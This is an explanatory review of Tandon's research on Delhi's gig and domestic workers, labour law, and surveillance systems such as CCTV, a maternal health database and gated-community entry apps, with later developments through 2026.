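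In Delhi, delivery workers went on strike far more often than news reports suggested, but few had contact with a union. They were also tired of researchers. On the first day of fieldwork, one guessed the writer had come to produce a report, because students often asked about his earnings for their assignments. Several others said talking to them was a waste of time.

When police detained striking workers, the writer, probably Tandon, used her new role as a union organiser to pass the case to the union's lawyers, who got them released. This helped the workers more than another interview would have, but it also gave her a stake in the union she was studying.

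The same complaint had come up in 2019, when a Delhi woman compared the researchers to platforms that collected workers' details and gave nothing back. In the final post in the series, three organisers say what would help. Javed Siddiqui wants researchers to work out how apps calculate pay and share their results with workers. Manju Goel wants them to teach organisers skills such as making posters and using AI tools, and to find ways to support them financially. She adds that unions can also overload researchers, who "don't know how to say no" (quoted by CASTAC). The three organisers already work with researchers, so their views may not reflect those of workers who refuse interviews.

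### Domestic work apps since 2024

The market has changed since the 2019 interviews, when Urban Company told the researchers that it had dropped on-demand cooking and care because most customers wanted regular, full-time help. BehanBox's *The App Fixes the Hour* (2026) dates the change to 2024, when new investment began to bring in on-demand services such as Snabbit, Urban Company's InstaHelp and later Pronto.

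InstaHelp launched in March 2025 as Insta Maid, at an introductory price of ₹49 an hour, according to The India Forum's *Should One Even Consider Making Domestic Work Part of the Gig Economy?* (2025). This was the price to customers, not necessarily what workers earned. Critics in The Migration Story argued that such pricing reinforces the low value Indian society places on domestic work.

The 2019 finding that on-demand apps offered only occasional cleaning, mostly by men, is therefore out of date. The original name "Insta Maid" suggests the company expected women to do the work. The study's wage comparison does not apply to these services either, because it was based on a different kind of job.

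Its findings on costs and control have held up better, at least for beauty work. The Caravan's *Platform for Change* describes beauticians repaying equipment loans through automatic deductions from their earnings, as workers had in 2019. Workers may be less isolated now, since BehanBox counts at least 18 collectives organising gig workers, including in home-based work. New fieldwork is needed to establish whether the women on the new domestic work apps face the same conditions.

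The Code on Social Security, passed in September 2020, covers platform workers through government schemes to which companies contribute, but does not make them employees. Sekharan, Furtado and Tandon write in their chapter that a companion law, the Industrial Relations Code, does not count platform workers as "workers", so it gives them no right to bargain collectively or raise industrial disputes. They also warn that eligibility for benefits depends on hours worked, which are hard to count for someone who uses several apps.

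In the executive summary of *Platforms, Power, and Politics*, Rathi and Tandon (2021) called for the law to treat on-demand companies as employers, and to require marketplaces and digital placement agencies to register with the government and enforce basic protections such as a minimum wage. Some states have passed their own laws. In July 2023, Rajasthan approved a surcharge on platform transactions to fund welfare, and Telangana's union won a law after nearly three years of campaigning.

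Rathi and Tandon also suggested using companies' databases to enrol domestic workers in social security. This could help establish how many domestic workers there are, which nobody knows. Feminism in India's *Platform Affiliation Must Not Determine Domestic Workers’ Labour Rights* (2026) gives an official estimate of about 4.75 million and unofficial ones of 10 to 50 million. But company databases would miss women who find work through neighbours or relatives, which was still the main route for experienced workers in 2019.

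## Case studies of surveillance and data systems

Tandon has also studied, mostly with Rathi, three systems that record people's movements or health. For each, she asks who benefits from the data and who has no say in how others collect and use it.

| | Delhi's security cameras | Mother and Child Tracking System | Gated-community apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Run by** | Police, other public bodies, private owners | Ministry of Health and Family Welfare | Private companies, for residents' associations |
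| **Records** | People in streets, markets and stations | Pregnant women and children up to five | Workers and other visitors |
| **Tandon's evidence** | 50 interviews | Documents and earlier research | Visits to four complexes, talks with 16 people |

### Delhi's security cameras

The push for cameras in Delhi followed the gang rape of a young woman there in December 2012, which set off protests across India. The central government created the Nirbhaya Fund for women's safety and gave technology a large role in it. Officials argued that visible cameras would deter attackers and make women feel safer, and that the footage would help solve crimes.

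Rathi and Tandon (2019), in *Capturing Gender and Class Inequities*, compared this case with the views of people who are watched by cameras and people who use them to watch others. They interviewed 15 women who used public spaces, 11 police officers, four people from the metro and its security force, seven from residents' associations, eight from businesses and five government officials. Some women declined because they felt they knew too little about cameras, so the women interviewed probably knew more about them than women who use public spaces generally do.

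The study uses data justice, which judges a data system by whether it treats people fairly. Rathi and Tandon chose a version by the researchers Heeks and Shekhar, which has five parts: who takes part in handling the data, whether the results are fair, whether people's rights are respected, whether powerful institutions support fairness, and who gets what overall. In her A+ Alliance entry, Tandon calls her approach urban data justice and reduces it to three questions: whom the data flows serve, who remains outside the system, and who owns it.

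Most of the cameras were privately owned. The police had installed about 5,000 by February 2018 and could use another 175,000 through a partnership with residents, shops and associations. In reply to an information request, the police said the Nirbhaya Fund had not paid for any of their own cameras. An official at the ministry in charge of the fund said the fund should not pay for cameras, because they helped investigations but did not make women safer. Even so, by April 2023, 46% of the fund's allocations were for surveillance and policing, according to Data + Feminism Lab's *A woman's place is in a safe city*.

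Most of the women supported cameras, but they expected someone to be watching the screens all the time, which did not happen. The police officers said cameras prevented little or no crime. The police unit for crimes against women and children had no part in running them. None of the women knew who was watching or which places the cameras covered, so their support is weak evidence of what they would think of the system if they understood it.

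Their reasons differed by class. Some middle-class women wanted cameras at the gates of their neighbourhoods to control outsiders such as working-class men, migrants and sex workers. Poorer women also wanted protection from the police. One group of street sellers in central Delhi said officers were often violent and detained them for thefts they had not committed. They hoped footage would prove their innocence, although other women doubted officers would bother to use it.

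This hope is plausible. According to Data + Feminism Lab, residents of Nalasopara, a mostly Muslim slum in Mumbai, put up their own cameras in 2013 to expose false arrests. But those residents owned the cameras, while Delhi's street sellers would have to ask the police for evidence of police misconduct.

Camera coverage also varied by area. Wealthy gated neighbourhoods had private cameras and state money for more, while the slums in the study had none, even those the government legally recognised. Slum residents wanted a few cameras at the entrances. Rathi and Tandon call this absence a "surveillance gap", and because of it they argue about the control of cameras rather than for their removal.

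Their conclusion that sex workers suffer most from being visible has less support, because it rests on earlier research and on other women's hostility rather than on sex workers' own accounts.

The women took a stricter view of privacy than the researchers did. When asked about leaked footage of couples being intimate on the metro, all but two of them blamed the couples. Like the police, they thought of privacy as something people have at home, a view that leaves little privacy for anyone who lives or works on the street. Yet police removed temporary cameras from areas where politicians lived, to protect the residents' privacy. Metro staff decided case by case whom to help, turning away husbands who were stalking their wives but helping parents find relatives who had run away.

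The study could not measure whether the cameras affected crime, because Rathi and Tandon did not compare crime rates before and after installation, or in places with and without cameras. The officers' doubts are useful evidence, but officers would not necessarily know when a camera had deterred an attack.

### Delhi's cameras since 2019

The interviews took place before the Delhi government's main camera rollout. Its public works department installed 274,389 cameras between September 2020 and March 2026, according to Rediff's *Security risk* (2026), and now plans to replace the 140,000 from the Chinese company Hikvision on security grounds. In October 2026 the chief minister announced 50,000 more cameras for women's safety and 100,000 smart streetlights, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi to install 1 lakh smart streetlights, 50,000 CCTV cameras* (2026).

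The official case now includes the claim in *Safety first* (Singh, 2026) that recorded crimes against women fell between 2016 and 2025 as the camera network grew. But emergency response also improved and the share of women in the police rose, so the fall cannot be credited to cameras alone. Recorded crime also depends on police accepting complaints, and women in the 2019 study said officers sometimes refused to investigate.

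Facial recognition has changed the system more than the extra cameras have. In 2019, officials hoped to add it, and police already treated protests as key places to watch. In July 2025, Delhi was preparing to switch on 3,500 cameras with AI to send alerts about crimes against women and other incidents, according to ThePrint's *3,500 AI-enabled cameras to guard Delhi under 'Safe City' project*. A year later, police used facial recognition at the Jantar Mantar protest site and identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500* (2026).

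A petition in the Delhi High Court challenges police surveillance at that protest. Kava and Karunakaran point out in *Explained* that India has no law specifically on facial recognition. McConvey (2026) reports in *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions* that the police nevertheless plan a wider facial recognition network.

Street cameras also do nothing about violence at home. Tandon's February 2021 article for GenderIT covers helplines for women facing abuse at home during the COVID-19 lockdown. About 47% of Indian women used a borrowed phone, and just over half of those borrowed it from their husband, who was often the abuser. Sometimes when a counsellor rang back, the abuser answered and said everything was fine. In a related piece, Tandon and Swaminathan called for more support for in-person help, such as a scheme in north-east India in which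 community health workers looked for women facing abuse.

### The Mother and Child Tracking System

India's health ministry began testing the Mother and Child Tracking System in 2009 and extended it nationwide in 2011. The government said the system would reduce deaths by helping pregnant women and young children get care on time. The database holds each woman's name, address, caste and contact details, her check-ups until 42 days after the birth, and her child's vaccinations up to the age of five. By 2018 it had registered 120 million pregnant women and 110 million children, according to Privacy International's *India's Mother and Child Tracking System*.

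In *Big Data and Reproductive Health in India*, Tandon evaluated the system using government reports, policy documents, journal articles and news coverage. A study based on such documents can examine what the system was designed to do and the problems others had documented, but not how patients experienced it.

In a separate article, *Why Does Reproductive Health Surveillance in India Need Our Urgent Attention?*, Tandon and Rathi argue that the database continues a long history of population control. The article first appeared in EPW Engage in February 2019, according to the Centre for Internet and Society. After independence, the Indian state treated reproductive health largely as a matter of lowering the birth rate and set targets for doing so. Health services sometimes met these targets by forcing women to be sterilised, often in unsafe conditions, or by paying poor rural women to agree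 to it. Official policy turned to universal healthcare in the 1990s, but Rathi and Tandon say that targets continued to shape practice.

They see the same priorities in the new data systems, whose aims include family planning and population control as well as better care. The tracking system records which women need counselling about sterilisation. Its replacement, the Reproductive and Child Health portal, also tracks couples before any pregnancy.

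The history is strong evidence that women have reason to distrust the state with this data, but weaker evidence against the database itself, because health workers also need to know who wants contraception so they can provide it. Rathi and Tandon give no example of anyone using the system to pressure a woman into sterilisation.

One of their examples does not fit the argument about population control. In 2016, a government minister proposed linking records of pregnancies and abortions to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, to stop people aborting female fetuses. Fewer abortions would mean more births, so the proposal is better evidence for their broader point that the state puts its own goals, even good ones, ahead of women's decisions.

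Rathi and Tandon distinguish between informational privacy (control over personal data) and decisional privacy (freedom to make choices about one's own body). A data leak could damage both. For example, an unmarried woman who fears that others will learn of her abortion may avoid a clinic. Rathi and Tandon also doubt that consent is enough protection, because 60% of women in India reported having no control over decisions about their own healthcare.

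The government began linking the database to Aadhaar in 2015, partly to pay a cash benefit to women who gave birth in health facilities. This creates a further risk, because an estimated 102 million people still had no Aadhaar card in 2019. Privacy International's *Country case-study*, which Tandon and Rathi edited, calls Aadhaar a restrictive condition for getting medical care.

The system may still have done some good. Privacy International cites evidence that combining it with the cash benefit led to significantly more births in health facilities, although many women had trouble getting the money. Data entry was also slow, and in some districts paper records took an average of 72 days to reach the database, about a quarter of a pregnancy. That delay makes the system less useful for care and less effective as surveillance. Under the newer portal, some health workers enter data on tablets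 in real time, which should improve care but also makes the privacy risks more serious.

HSTP's *Digital health data and gendered disembodiment in India* (2025) discusses arrests for child marriage in Assam. The version from King's College London argues that the authorities relied on personal health records, and that poor women face more of this monitoring because they depend on public clinics. The arrests were meant to enforce a law that protects girls, but a pregnant teenager who expects a clinic visit to lead to an arrest has a reason to stay away.

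The Centre for Internet and Society proposes collecting data for local health workers to use, rather than to meet national targets, and protecting patients' freedom to decide. This would keep the records that help with care.

### Gated-community apps

At a meeting in south Delhi that Rathi and Tandon observed for the camera study, residents and police discussed guards, drivers and domestic workers as potential criminals. Apps for housing complexes make this suspicion routine. MyGate claims to serve more than 25,000 complexes in India, and its rival NoBrokerHood claims 18,000.

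Tandon and Rathi (2024), in *The Platform Economy’s Gatekeeping of Class and Caste Dominance in Urban India*, studied how these apps work. At four complexes in Delhi, they talked to six guards, seven platform and domestic workers, and three members of residents' associations. They also read the companies' terms and marketing.

When a delivery worker arrives at a housing complex that uses the MyGate app, a guard takes a photograph and enters the worker's name, phone number and company. The resident then approves the visit. The app can alert guards if the worker stays too long or goes to the wrong part of the complex. It also saves the worker's details in a database that other complexes using MyGate can search.

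Domestic workers get a passcode, and each use of it adds to an attendance record. Every household in the complex, not just her employer's, can see when a worker comes and goes, and residents can share ratings and reviews of her. Employers can also use the app to list cash or goods they have given her. If an employer forgets, guards may hold her on suspicion of theft when she leaves.

The essay's main example is Ashrit, who had delivered packages and groceries for three years. He said he did not much mind the identity checks, but he was bothered by waiting when customers forgot to approve his entry. The waits were a problem because his company promised delivery in ten minutes. Tandon and Rathi suggest that he was resigned to surveillance because he could not refuse it and keep his job. They may be right, but their interpretation goes beyond what he said, which is in some tension with Tandon's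 commitment to start from workers' own accounts.

The evidence on caste is also indirect. Because the subject was sensitive, Tandon and Rathi did not ask people about their caste and used earlier research to interpret the interviews. They do have direct evidence of segregation, including a notice that barred delivery workers from a residents' lift. But a study of four complexes cannot show how common such rules are, or how much the apps add to existing discrimination.

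Residents defended the apps on grounds of safety and convenience. Viraj, a member of a residents' association, said visitors and vendors had previously come in without any checks, which he called a serious security concern. His association chose MyGate because the app already had profiles of workers in the neighbourhood. The basic service was also free. The essay has no data on theft or violence, so it cannot show whether the apps make residents safer.

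MyGate says it follows European data protection rules and collects only what it needs. But Tandon and Rathi found no way for workers to see their own records, although those rules would give them that right. The company also has a commercial interest in the data. It sells advertising to businesses that want to reach wealthy households, and Urban Company invested ₹500 million (about $6.1 million) in MyGate after the two integrated their services.

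In the anthology by Tandon and colleagues, Tandon and Rathi call for workers to own data about themselves, consent to its use and be able to challenge decisions based on it. Ownership is the hardest of these to apply, because the record of a visit concerns the resident as well as the worker. A right to see and correct the record would be simpler and would help a worker with an unfair review. Tandon and Rathi also want a law against discrimination by private bodies, including housing associations and apps, that would apply whether or not workers count as employees.

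The essay, published in April 2024, describes India's data protection law as a bill with no clear date for passage, but Parliament had already passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023.

Residents' associations in Delhi still decide who may enter and admit domestic and delivery workers only after careful checks, according to a 2026 essay by Gill, Grewal and Sandhu for the geography journal Antipode. The essay covers gates, guards and cameras in general, so it remains unclear whether the apps have since given workers access to their records.
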